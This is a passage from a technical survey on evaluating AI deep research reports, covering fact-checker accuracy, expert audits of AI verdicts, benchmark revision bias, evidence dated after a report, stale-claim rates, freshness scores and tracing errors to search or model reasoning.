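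The checking model's own memory is poor evidence for such claims. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a study of how misleading documents lead research systems to false conclusions, the verifier accepts a document if either a web search or the model's memory from training corroborates it. Since that memory may be out of date, this rule could let a stale claim pass. *CompareDR* forbids its checker from relying on memory, which is safer.

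A claim can be judged supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Wang and colleagues divide inconclusive claims into those with conflicting evidence, where credible sources disagree, and those without enough information. This distinction helps because more searching may turn up the missing information, while resolving a conflict between credible sources may require an expert.

An inconclusive verdict can also mean that the checker failed to use the evidence it had. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through a checker built on a small language model. When the checker searched small collections chosen to contain the evidence, a single search found everything needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. The checker still labelled 34 clearly true or false claims as lacking evidence, although the model had been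 given the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model gave no verdict on 15 of those 33 claims. It did give one on the other 18, but automatic rules meant to catch inconsistent answers overturned it. For example, the model reasoned correctly that a claim about Labor Day was false but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule then found no passage that supported the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

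Finding evidence was also hard in realistic collections. With the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and more elaborate search procedures did not make up the loss. An evaluator who gets many inconclusive verdicts should therefore read some of the evidence before deciding whether to improve the search or the judge.

### An automatic check of nine systems

*DeepResearchEval*, published in January 2026, applies this approach to whole reports under the name "active fact-checking". GPT-5-mini splits each report into sections and picks out the main checkable statements. It then searches Google and opens pages for up to 30 turns, using the section and the original task as context. It labels each statement "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown", and records the address of each source, an excerpt and its reasoning. "Wrong" covers statements that sources contradict or that mix correct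 and incorrect details. "Unknown" applies if the evidence is insufficient for any part of the statement.

The table converts the average counts per report into percentages. All the reports date from August to November 2025.

| System | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | 58 | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemini | 87 | 77% | 5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 25 | 76% | 7% | 16% |
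| OpenAI | 46 | 76% | 6% | 18% |
| Qwen | 37 | 72% | 9% | 17% |
| Doubao | 81 | 69% | 9% | 21% |
| Grok | 47 | 62% | 12% | 27% |
| Claude | 57 | 61% | 11% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 61 | 59% | 15% | 26% |

The study ranks systems by the share of "Right" statements, so a statement that the checker could not confirm or refute ("Unknown") lowers a system's score as much as a "Wrong" one. Such statements account for about half of the 23-point gap between Manus and Perplexity. The number of wrong statements per report can also mislead. DeepSeek has the fewest, averaging 1.8 compared with 4.2 for Gemini, but Gemini makes more than three times as many statements and gets a smaller share of them wrong.

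The published examples suggest that the checker is strict, which is sometimes useful. One report stated that training the model DeepSeek V3 took "2,788M" hours of computing on a type of AI chip. A human expert accepted this, but the checker flagged it because the true figure is 2.788 million, a thousandth of that. Another report put the cost of basic AI systems for sorting patients by urgency at $50,000 to $200,000. The checker found a source with exactly that range but still returned "Unknown" because other sources gave different ranges.

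Some "Wrong" verdicts are also doubtful. One claim was that the Chinese company SMIC was mass-producing 5-nanometre chips, which are more advanced than the 7-nanometre chips it was known to make. The checker cited articles from September 2023 and February 2024, concluded that no reliable source had confirmed the claim by mid-2024, and marked it "Wrong". That evidence was at least 18 months older than the reports and did not contradict the claim. The verdict should have been "Unknown" under the checker's own rules.

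### What experts miss

Human verdicts can also be wrong, as *DeepResearchEval* found when it rechecked disputed statements. *DeepFact* (March 2026) measured how often specialists judge such claims correctly. It recruited doctoral students with first-author papers in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, received reports from three deep research systems, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, so five students presumably checked them.

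A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by planting an error in a real sentence from a report. In one, they swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance. In another, they changed "about one per 1,000" bacterial cells to one in 300. In a third, they described one of several factors in language learners' listening scores as the "primary factor". The supported test claims were narrow statements, such as a single statistic, whose citations the researchers had confirmed. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

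Working alone, the specialists judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly, or 60.8%. The researchers planned four unsupported claims for every supported one, and the final set has 120 planted errors, so answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%. The low score mostly reflects planted errors that the specialists missed. They must have caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 errors (53% to 73%), depending on how many of the 23 supported claims they judged correctly.

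Because of this mix, the 60.8% score also does not show how accurate the same people would be on an ordinary report. They could have reached that score by catching 66 of the planted errors and accepting 21 of the 23 supported claims, or by catching 75 and accepting only 12. Among the test set's claims without planted errors, 27% were unsupported. With that mix, the first pattern would give an accuracy of about 82% and the second about 55%. The unsupported share in a whole report is probably below 27%, because the researchers deliberately oversampled claims that an AI checker had flagged as likely errors. The study does show that specialists overlook many subtle errors in their own field.

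### Letting experts audit AI verdicts

*DeepFact* proposes a remedy called Audit-then-Score, which lets the labels in a benchmark (a standard test set) be revised. Experts first label the claims on their own. An AI checker then judges the same claims and, wherever its verdict differs from a label, submits that verdict with evidence. An auditor compares the explanations for the two verdicts and accepts the checker's if its evidence is stronger. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the checker receives a score only after that.

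The specialists audited three checkers in turn, without knowing how good each one was. The first was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent, running on GPT-4.1, followed by two versions of DeepFact-Eval, one running on GPT-4.1 and the other on GPT-5. The specialists' accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4% after the first round, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. *DeepFact* concludes that experts are better at auditing than at labelling claims from scratch.

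Its figures for the first round show why. They are percentages, but they correspond to these counts:

| Expert alone | AI checker | Expert after the audit | Test claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

The specialists corrected 32 of the 40 mistakes where the checker had the right answer, and none of the 16 where it had the wrong one. The study had no comparison group that looked again without AI, but the lack of any corrections among those 16 suggests that a second look alone would have fixed few mistakes. The specialists also kept 19 of the 23 correct verdicts that the checker disputed.

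Building the benchmark took over 400 hours of expert work, about two-thirds of it on the initial labelling, before any audit. Auditing only some of the disagreements saves part of the expert time needed after labelling. In a replay of the results, final accuracy was 89.5% when a random three-quarters of the disagreements were audited, and 76.2% when a quarter were.

### Comparing the checkers

*DeepFact* scored several checkers on 621 claims, counting both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. All the checkers used GPT-4.1 except the one in the last row.

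| Checker | Correct verdicts | Supported claims it accepted | Cost per claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | Negligible |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | – | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
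| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | Not given |

About 60% of the claims were supported, so a checker that accepted everything would have scored around 60%. The first three checkers, which rely on search snippets, did no better because they rejected many true claims. GPT-Researcher, an open-source deep research system, accepted almost every supported claim but also about three-quarters of the unsupported ones, often because a source was merely on the same topic. A larger search budget did not help it. DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 15 reports, the lead could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 23 points.

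Checking 200 claims individually with DeepFact-Eval costs $232, or $1.16 a claim, and at 83.4% accuracy about 33 of the verdicts will be wrong. Checking related claims in groups of ten costs $42 and gives about 47 wrong verdicts. Individual checks avoid about 14 errors for an extra $190, or over $13 per error. Grouping seems good enough for a first pass, after which the evaluator can individually check the claims that matter most.

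### Does a revised benchmark favour its revisers?

Every accepted revision replaces a label with the checker's verdict, so an audit can raise that checker's score but never lower it. Suppose a benchmark of 100 claims has 15 wrong labels. A checker is right about those 15 claims and wrong about 15 others, so its true accuracy is 85%. It disagrees with 30 labels, and the auditor accepts its 15 correct proposals and 5 of its incorrect ones. The benchmark now has 5 wrong labels instead of 15, but all 5 match the checker's mistakes. The checker scores 90%, while a checker that made no mistakes would score only 95%.

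*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines evidence that AI systems are improving themselves, expresses the problem as a formula. A system is developed to satisfy one judge, and a second grader then audits the result. Let *b* be the first judge's bias towards a system, and let *λ* measure how far the audit grader shares that bias, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On average,

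measured gain − true gain = *λ* × (change in *b*)

If the bias grows by 8 points and *λ* is 0.5, the audit will overstate the improvement by 4 points. New test questions do not remove this error if the grader shares the judge's biases.

In *DeepFact*, SmolAgents and the two versions of DeepFact-Eval proposed revisions to the labels, and all three appear in the comparison above. SAFE, VeriScore, FIRE and GPT-Researcher could not challenge labels. This probably gives DeepFact-Eval some advantage, though hardly enough to explain a lead of 14 points or more. In the first round, the audit corrected 32 test answers and made only 4 others wrong. The 16 mistakes that expert and checker shared are a greater concern, because the procedure audits only disagreements and would miss them.

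Tests that the checkers did not help to label give a partial answer. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact (scientific claims), 82% in Factcheck-Bench (general claims), and only 55% in a third set, ExpertQA. Experts who re-examined 30 of the ExpertQA disagreements without seeing either verdict sided with DeepFact-Eval in 28, so many of the labels it disagreed with were probably wrong. *DeepFact* raises the SciFact figure to an estimated 94.7% after a similar review. But the reviewers looked only at disagreements, so they could not find wrong labels that DeepFact-Eval had agreed with, and their corrections could raise its score but not lower it.

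*DeepFact* proposes that maintainers keep using hidden test claims to detect a decline in quality, and that experts re-audit the benchmark once revisions have changed more than 5% of its verdicts. Each version would have a number and a list of changes, and every published score would have to name its version. However, 84% of the hidden claims are unsupported, so accuracy on them could rise if the labels drifted towards rejecting too much. A set balanced between supported and unsupported claims would detect drift in either direction. The maintainers could also keep a sample of ordinary claims labelled by experts who never see an AI verdict, and check whether it ranks checkers in the same order as the revised benchmark. These checks will matter more for future versions, because *DeepFact* plans to have AI auditors make most of the revisions.

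### Evidence from after the report date

A thorough search can also find evidence that did not exist when the system wrote the report. For example, SciFact, published in 2020, includes the claim that medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. SciFact labels the claim true, and a 2011 study supports it. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim, and the expert who reviewed the case pointed to a 2024 study with longer follow-up that found a modestly higher risk of cardiovascular disease. A report written in 2020 could not have cited that study. The 2024 study also covered a broader range of conditions than "serious events", so it may not refute the claim as worded.

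In such cases, a checker can return two verdicts, one based on evidence public by the report date and one that also includes later evidence. Readers today need the second verdict because, if the newer study is right and covers the claim, the claim was never true. But only the first verdict is a fair basis for judging the system that wrote the report, and it requires a date limit on the checker's searches.

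*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) measured how much evidence published after a claim helps a language model check it. The model judged 2,513 claims from AVeriTeC, a set of real claims with web evidence. It was correct on 78.2% when the evidence was dated on or before the day of the claim, and on 84.4% with no date limit. The difference is partly because the limit left 54% of the claims with no evidence. Among claims that still had evidence, removing the limit raised accuracy by 3.1 points, which Lu and Setiawan treat as the upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The date limit made no difference on a second set, where few of the pages were published after the claims.

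The checker in *OpenFC* removes search results published after the claim, then checks the date again before opening a page and rejects pages whose date it cannot determine. This is stricter than a search engine's date filter, but it still depends on the dates that pages show, which El Lahib and colleagues found can be wrong. Rejecting undated pages can also exclude a lot of evidence. Lu and Setiawan found a trustworthy publication date for only 40% of the pieces of evidence in AVeriTeC, and for another 40% they had only the date of an archived copy. An archived copy proves only that the page existed by the date of the copy, so a copy made after the claim doesn't show whether the page came before it.

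Rejecting every later page would also discard good evidence about the past. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) excludes later evidence only if it relies on someone's check of the same claim or reveals something unknown at the time. For example, an article from 30 March 2016 about an incident behind a claim made on 2 March is still usable. A checker of research reports can likewise use dated facts about the earlier period from a later page and ignore anything that became public after the report date.

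The change log of a revisable benchmark should make the same distinction, stating whether the old label was already wrong on the evidence available at the time or whether the evidence has changed since. Otherwise, if an auditor relabels a claim from a 2025 report because of a 2027 study, every system that made the claim in 2025 will lose a point even though the study did not yet exist.

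## Counting out-of-date claims

Some claims that fail an independent check were once true. Evaluators can count these out-of-date claims in two ways. One is to choose facts that changed on a known date, ask a system about them, and count how often it gives the old answer. The results are easy to interpret but cover only the questions the evaluator chose. The other is to label the out-of-date claims in whatever the system writes. This shows what readers actually receive, but someone has to recognise each out-of-date claim and decide what to compare the total with.

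### The stale rate

The simplest figure divides the stale claims in a report by all its claims. It shows how much of the report is out of date, but not how well the system copes with change, because most claims had no chance of being stale. A dated claim about 2019 can't go out of date, and a claim about the present is safe if the answer has been the same for decades. The stale rate should therefore cover only claims about the present whose answer has changed:

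Stale rate = stale claims / claims about the present whose answer has changed

Suppose two systems each write a report with 100 claims.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims about the present | 45 | 60 |
| Claims about the present whose answer has changed | 10 | 36 |
| Stale claims | 6 | 9 |
| Stale claims as a share of all claims | 6% | 9% |
| Stale rate | 60% | 25% |

System B leaves its reader more stale claims to correct, but only because its subject changes faster. It was much better at noticing changes. It makes sense to publish both figures, because the share of all claims matters to someone using the report and the stale rate matters to someone choosing or improving a system.

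"Has changed" needs a starting point, since almost every office has changed holders at some time. In a test built around a model's training, the natural choice is the training cutoff. For a report, the evaluator can fix a period in advance, such as the three years before the report date. Claims that went out of date before that period should be counted separately, because they are not in the denominator.

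The evaluator also has to investigate correct claims, because some of them belong in the denominator. For a report dated August 2026, "Enrique Lores is PayPal's CEO" is one of these, because PayPal changed its CEO that year. An evaluator who investigates only the errors will find system A's 6 stale claims but miss the other 4 claims needed to calculate the rate.

A change can take effect before it becomes public. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a test of AI agents in investment research, includes a task about which funds a manager was running as of 24 December 2025, counting only appointments that were both in effect and public by then. One appointment took effect on 23 December but was not disclosed until 25 December. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly included that fund, although it had retrieved the disclosure date. Missing an appointment that is not yet public is an unavoidable error, like naming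 Chriss as PayPal's CEO late on 2 February, and evaluators can count such errors separately.

Even a public change takes time to reach AI search services. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put test pages on their own websites and logged every request for them. They found that services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse stored copies of pages, so answers can reflect an old version for anywhere from 30 minutes to a day or more after a change. They also asked the services about public counters that only go up, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain, so they could tell from the number in each answer exactly how old the copy was. A grace period of a day or two would allow for this lag.

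### Asking about facts that have changed

The PayPal prompt comes from a test by Walters and colleagues, which uses 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any model they tested. They left out changes announced before 1 February. Apart from the drug labels, the facts cover company finance (52), athletes' transfers (47), deaths (43), changes of senior company officers (13) and the classification of chemicals (8). Because the old and new values of each fact are known, the grader can tell an out-of-date answer from one that is wrong in some other way.

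The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with OpenAI's live search. Then, for each of 223 facts, they gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the same ten saved search results. One of the ten results always contained the current answer, so any model that gave an old answer had also been given the current one. In 62 cases, the researchers had to insert that result themselves.

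| What the model did | Stale answers | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened no page | 87 of 1,366 | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 17 of 990 | 1.7% |
| Cited a page it had opened | 8 of 632 | 1.3% |

The rows differ in more than whether a page was opened, so opening pages might not cut stale answers by four-fifths. The small model qwen3-8b opened no page in 76.0% of its searches, compared with 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b, so the first row mostly describes a few models that rarely opened pages. Sports questions also account for much of the gap. When the open-weight models answered these without opening a page, 53 of 262 answers were stale, compared with 1 of 48 when they cited a page they had opened. Without those sports answers, the stale rates are 3.1% and 1.2%, respectively.

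A smaller experiment gives better evidence that reading helps. Walters and colleagues took 50 outdated claims about which club an athlete plays for and put the athlete's current Wikipedia page into the prompt. When gemma-4-31b had to find the page itself, it accepted 14 of the 50 claims, but with the page in the prompt it accepted none. For gpt-oss-20b, the count fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. For qwen3-8b, it fell only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49, so a model can still follow older information even with the current page in its prompt.

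When open questions asked for sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale answers contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers. An ordinary citation check would therefore have caught most of these stale answers. The test probably made them easier to catch, because the saved results always included a current page that the model could cite. On the live web, the model may find and cite only an old page, and the citation will then pass the check.

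The published accuracy figures leave out questions that a model declined to answer, which can make a cautious model look better. On open questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 95.4% (165 of 173) and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 94.4% (201 of 213), so GLM-5.3-Flash had the lower score despite giving 36 more correct answers. A stale rate has the same weakness, because a system can lower it by declining to answer or, in a report, by avoiding subjects that change. The number of refusals should appear next to the stale rate.

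These rates probably understate how often the same models would make stale claims in a research report, which is written in free prose. Most of the prompts required a fixed final line, usually with "cannot verify" among the options, so that a program could grade the answer. In a check without search, adding this line lowered Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 percentage points compared with free prose.

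The model's task also affects how often it misses out-of-date claims. In one part of the test, the model received a short list of facts about a person or a drug, one of which was out of date. gpt-oss-120b missed the out-of-date fact in 23 of 132 cases (17%) when asked whether the list was accurate, and in 29 of 44 cases (66%) when asked only for sources. A deep research system that adds citations to a finished draft may miss out-of-date claims in a similar way.

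Legal answers need a separate score for the version of the law they use, because an answer can reach the right outcome from a law no longer in force. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested two models on 115 questions about law that had changed after their training. It scored the outcome separately from whether the model had applied the right version of the statute. Without search, ChatGPT 5.1 scored 0.18 to 0.21 out of 1 on legal reasoning and choice of version, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.08 to 0.11. On every measure, both models scored between 0.25 and 0.67 with web search and between 0.78 and 0.88 with a curated collection of laws.

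If a test contains only changed facts, the newest page is always right. Hu and colleagues examined two existing tests of changing knowledge and found that nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by picking the latest. This approach fails when a question is about the past. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of deep research on everyday and work tasks, reports that agents sometimes used current figures even when the task specified an earlier cutoff. Walters and colleagues included about 120 control facts that had not changed, such as players who had stayed at the same club since March 2024 or earlier. Adding some questions about past dates would also catch models that simply favor the newest source.

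### Labelling what systems write

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study organised by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 free-form answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found significant problems with accuracy in 20% of the answers. Outdated information was one of the most common problems. In late May 2025, for example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot stated that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. But the study gives no separate rate for outdated information, and the EBU's press release (2025) describes the 20% as "including hallucinated details and outdated information".

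Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) counted out-of-date claims separately in *CryptoAnalystBench*. They selected 198 cryptocurrency questions that real users had asked an AI analyst, and phrased them so they would still make sense as the market moved. Five models answered every question at length, using web search and market data. AI judges then assessed the responses in several ways, three of which are covered here.

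| Model | Fabricated claims | Responses labelled stale or missing dates | Freshness score (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT OSS 120B | 5.5% | 14.1% | 8.27 |
| GLM 4.7 | 1.2% | 13.6% | 8.46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 8.78 |
| Qwen 235B | 1.8% | 17.2% | 8.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 8.77 |

A claim counts as fabricated here if nothing the model retrieved supports it. Most of the other claims matched the retrieved material directly (62% to 75% of all claims, depending on the model), and the rest followed from it by rounding, arithmetic or reasonable interpretation. This measures whether claims are grounded in the retrieved material, not whether they are true, so a price copied from last month's web page counts as grounded even if the response presents it as today's.

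The table's first column is a share of claims and the second is a share of responses, so the larger numbers in the second column don't show that outdated information is a bigger problem than fabrication. If a typical response contains 50 claims and fabricated claims occur independently, GPT-5.2's fabrication rate of 1.55% means that 54% of its responses would contain at least one. By comparison, 4.5% of its responses have the staleness label. If each of those contains one outdated or undated claim, the rate is 0.09% of all its claims. On these assumptions, fabrication is more common by either measure.

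The staleness label also combines two faults, since it applies if information is outdated or if the response does not make clear what time it refers to. In one published example, the question was which cryptocurrencies were outperforming Bitcoin that day. The response used old 24-hour price changes from web pages, although current market data showed materially different values. A response with correct figures but no dates could receive the same label, so the table does not show how many of Qwen 235B's 34 labelled responses contain outdated information.

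Eswaran and colleagues report that their AI classifier identified error types with 93.45% accuracy against human labels. This is weak evidence that the classifier detects errors well, because most of the labels are rare. Averaged over the seven error types and five models, the published rates imply that a given label applies to only about 7% of responses. If the human labels were equally rare, a classifier that found no errors would be right about 93% of the time. A more useful test would measure what share of the stale responses the classifier caught and what share of its staleness labels were correct.

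### Freshness scores

The last column of the table is a freshness score, a rating of how up to date a whole response is. An AI judge gave each response from 1 to 10 points for what Eswaran and colleagues call temporal relevance. Human experts used the same scale on a sample of one model's responses, and their agreement with the judge, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.39. This measure compares two averages:

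κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores for the same response) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

Kappa is 1 when the scores agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than randomly paired scores. Because the formula squares the differences, a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one. For example, if randomly paired scores had an average squared difference of 4, a kappa of 0.39 would mean that the two scores for the same response had an average squared difference of 2.44.

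Kappa can be low even when the judge and the experts usually give similar scores. If nearly every response gets an 8 or a 9, randomly paired scores will also be close, so even one-point disagreements can lower kappa substantially. That may have happened here, since the judge's averages for the five models all fall between 8.27 and 8.78. Scores that close together also aren't much use for finding stale responses. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 have almost identical freshness scores, although Kimi's responses received the staleness label nearly twice as often. Qwen 235B has a higher freshness score than GPT OSS 120B despite having more responses labelled stale.

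A freshness score can also penalise correct historical information. The judge's criteria reward recent data except when a question explicitly asks for historical information, and that exception may not cover historical sentences in an answer about the present. For example, one question in the set is about Solana's highest price ever and whether the cryptocurrency could reach it again. A good answer has to include an old price, and the judge could mark it down for that.

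*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a study of chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, avoids some of these problems by using human annotators. But its "timeliness" criterion covers both whether a response is current and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. A chatbot could therefore score better by adding a warning to an old figure, which helps readers but doesn't make the figure current.

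Freshness scores work better when the judge has information about what has changed. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) produced three reports on each of 20 fast-changing topics. One used current information from December 2025, and the other two imitated systems whose knowledge ended in January 2025 and January 2024. They scored the reports with the fixed criteria from *DeepResearch Bench* and with their own method, in which an AI agent searches the web and then writes a checklist of current facts.

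| Information in the report | Comprehensiveness, fixed criteria | Coverage, current checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 50.02 | 79.35 |
| January 2025 | 50.04 | 44.80 |
| January 2024 | – | 22.34 |

For a report on the legal status of TikTok in the United States, one of the fixed criteria was whether the report gave the deadline for the app's sale. A report could meet this criterion with a deadline that had already passed, whereas the checklist required the current deadline of 23 January 2026. The checklist is therefore far more sensitive to old information, but it measures what a report covers, not how many of its claims are out of date. A report that discussed only the history of the dispute would score badly even if none of its claims were out of date.

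### A labelling procedure

To count out-of-date claims properly, a checker has to label each claim separately and determine what time it refers to before checking whether it is true.

1. Find the time the claim refers to, from its wording and context.
2. If the claim is about a past date or period, check it against the facts of that time. It may be true, false or misdated, but it is never stale, however old the information is.
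3. If the claim is about the present, find the correct answer on the report date and when that answer last changed. Label the claim current, stale, premature or never true. Whatever the label, record whether the answer changed during the chosen period.
4. If the time remains unclear and the reasonable readings lead to different verdicts, label the claim undated.
5. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, label the claim unverifiable and leave it out of the stale rate.

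The age of the cited source belongs in a separate column. *DeepFact*, for example, has an "out-of-date source" error type for reports that rely on outdated or retracted sources without a disclosure.

The following three sentences come from an imaginary report of 10 February 2026 about Corvin, an invented cryptocurrency exchange.

| Sentence | What the checker finds | Label | In the denominator? |
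| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Corvin charges 0.5% per trade." | The fee fell from 0.5% to 0.3% on 20 January 2026 | Stale | Yes |
| "In 2023, Corvin charged 0.8% per trade." | The fee was 0.8% throughout 2023 | True | No |
| "Trading on Corvin rose by 12% in 24 hours." | Trading rose by 12% on 6 February, when the source was written, but fell by 3% in the day before the report | Undated | No, but reported separately |

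The category in *CryptoAnalystBench* would group the first and third sentences together, and a freshness score might penalise the second for containing a three-year-old fee. With separate labels, the checker can show how much the undated claims affect the stale rate. System A's report had 10 claims whose answers had changed, and 6 of them were stale. Suppose it also contains 5 undated claims that would be stale if they were about the present. Counting those as stale raises the stale rate from 6 out of 10 (60%) to 11 out of 15 (73%).

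Some answers contain both the old value and the new one. In the EBU study, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. Yadav found that an AI judge sometimes marked answers correct even though they contained the stale value, so those answers counted towards both accuracy and the stale rate. Murshed (2026) calls answers that name both values "hedged" in *StaleBench*, a test of how AI agents retrieve stored facts. In a report, the checker can usually avoid the problem by splitting the sentence into separate claims. Copilot's claim that Francis is pope is stale, and its claim that he died on 21 April 2025 is true.

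Murshed compares the value in the answer with the value that is correct when the question is asked, regardless of which stored version the answer came from, so an old value that has become true again counts as correct. Similarly, if a report names a returning office-holder but cites an article from their first term, a checker can count the claim as current and record the article's age in the source column.

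## Tracing an error to the search, the source or the model

To prevent out-of-date claims, a developer has to know how they got into the report, because better search will not help if the model found the new page but used the old one. If a report from August 2026 names Alex Chriss as PayPal's CEO, the error could have at least four causes, each of which leaves different traces in the log.

| Cause | What the log would contain |
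| --- | --- |
| Bad query | Searches such as "Alex Chriss PayPal strategy", which assume the answer |
| Poor search results | A search for "PayPal CEO" that returned only pages from before 3 February 2026 |
| Old page believed over a new one | Results that include one page naming Lores and another naming Chriss |
| The model's memory | No retrieved page that names the CEO, or no search on the subject at all |

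An evaluator needs the queries, results and opened pages from the record sheet to tell these apart, because the report will probably not cite a page that the model found and ignored.

Even with a complete log, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether the model got Chriss's name from memory or from an old page. The evaluator can remove the pages that name Chriss and run the model again. If it still names him, its memory is enough to cause the error. If it now names Lores, the old pages probably contributed to the error. Both can contribute, because a model may be more likely to repeat an old page's claim when the claim matches what the model learned in training.

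### Replaying a wrong answer

Hu and colleagues automated this kind of test in a tool called TREKTRACE. It needs the question, the correct answer, the search log, and one or more "gold" pages known to contain the evidence.

TREKTRACE first checks whether the search found that evidence. It compares the addresses of the gold pages with all the addresses the search returned, including those the model never cited. If they don't match, an AI judge reduces the gold pages to a sentence or two, such as "Lores became PayPal's CEO on 1 March 2026", and looks for that information in the other results, since another page may contain the same fact. If it is missing there too, a judge decides whether the queries were reasonable. TREKTRACE records a *retrieval* failure if they were and a *pre-retrieval* failure if they were not.

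TREKTRACE then tests the model's reasoning, whatever the search test found. The model answers the question again using only the gold pages. A wrong answer is an *interpretation* failure, for example because the model misread a table. If the answer is right, the model answers once more with the gold pages mixed, unlabeled, into the original search results. A wrong answer now is a *distraction* failure. If the search had found the evidence and the model answers correctly both times, TREKTRACE labels the original error *randomness* because it did not recur.

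One error can therefore have two labels. For example, the search may have missed the announcement about Lores, and the model may still name Chriss when TREKTRACE adds the announcement to the results. In that case, fixing the search would not have corrected the answer.

No label covers errors that come from what the model learned in training. If the model repeats something from training despite having the right page, the error counts as interpretation or distraction. If it had no relevant page, the error counts as a retrieval or pre-retrieval failure. So the labels show which stage failed, but not always where the wrong name came from.

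Two doctoral students reviewed TREKTRACE's labels for 94 errors, and their agreement with the tool was 0.93 (Cohen's kappa). Most of the few disagreements were cases where TREKTRACE reported a search failure although another page contained the same evidence. The agreement figure may be somewhat high because the students checked labels they could see instead of assigning their own.

The procedure also appears to run each test only once, so its diagnosis can be wrong by chance. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 80% of the time, whichever pages it has. It will pass the first rerun and fail the second in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases, and TREKTRACE will wrongly attribute those failures to distraction. Repeating both reruns several times would show whether the extra pages lower the success rate.

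### What held back the leading models

GPT-5.4 scored highest on the 144 questions, with 70.1%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 64.6%. Hu and colleagues examined both models' failures and found that conflicting evidence after retrieval was the main bottleneck.

| Failures involving | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning after retrieval | 88.9% | 100% |
| The query or the search | 27.8% | 23.1% |

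The columns add up to more than 100% because some failures have two labels. The percentages and the published significance tests are consistent with 18 failures for GPT-5.4 (13 involving only reasoning, 2 only the search, and 3 both) and 26 for Gemini (20 involving only reasoning and 6 both). On these figures, adding the missing evidence to the search results would have fixed only 2 of the 44 answers. GPT-5.4 had 43 wrong answers, so this analysis leaves out 25 of them, presumably including those where the answer key was out of date.

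GPT-5.4's score depended heavily on the search tool. With the search service Tavily (41.0%) or the search tool from Anthropic's Claude (43.1%), it did worse than with no search. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B did better with Claude's search (47.2%) than with OpenAI's (42.4%). The failures in the table are those that remained when GPT-5.4 had its best search tool, and search might account for many more with a worse one.

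The choice of questions also affects which errors an evaluation finds. Of the 144 questions, 64 come from a set whose writers revised each question until leading models consistently failed. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) examined failures on BrowseComp, where the answers are hard to find, and attributed about 78% of them to the choice of search direction. It gives each failed run one label, for the earliest error from which the agent could not recover, so it would not count a later misreading of the evidence. To learn what limits a particular system, an evaluator has to test it on the kind of question its users ask.

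### When an old page overturns a correct answer

A model that gives the current answer on its own can still switch to an old one after reading an outdated document. Ahmed and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 317 facts that had been reversed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a 40-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies' interpretations of the law.

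Their overturn rate covers only the questions that a model answers correctly without any document. Let *E* be that set of questions. For each question *i* in *E*, let *a*ᵢ be the model's answer after it reads the outdated document, and *y*ᵢ the current answer. Then

Overturn rate = (1 / |*E*|) × Σ 1[*a*ᵢ ≠ *y*ᵢ]

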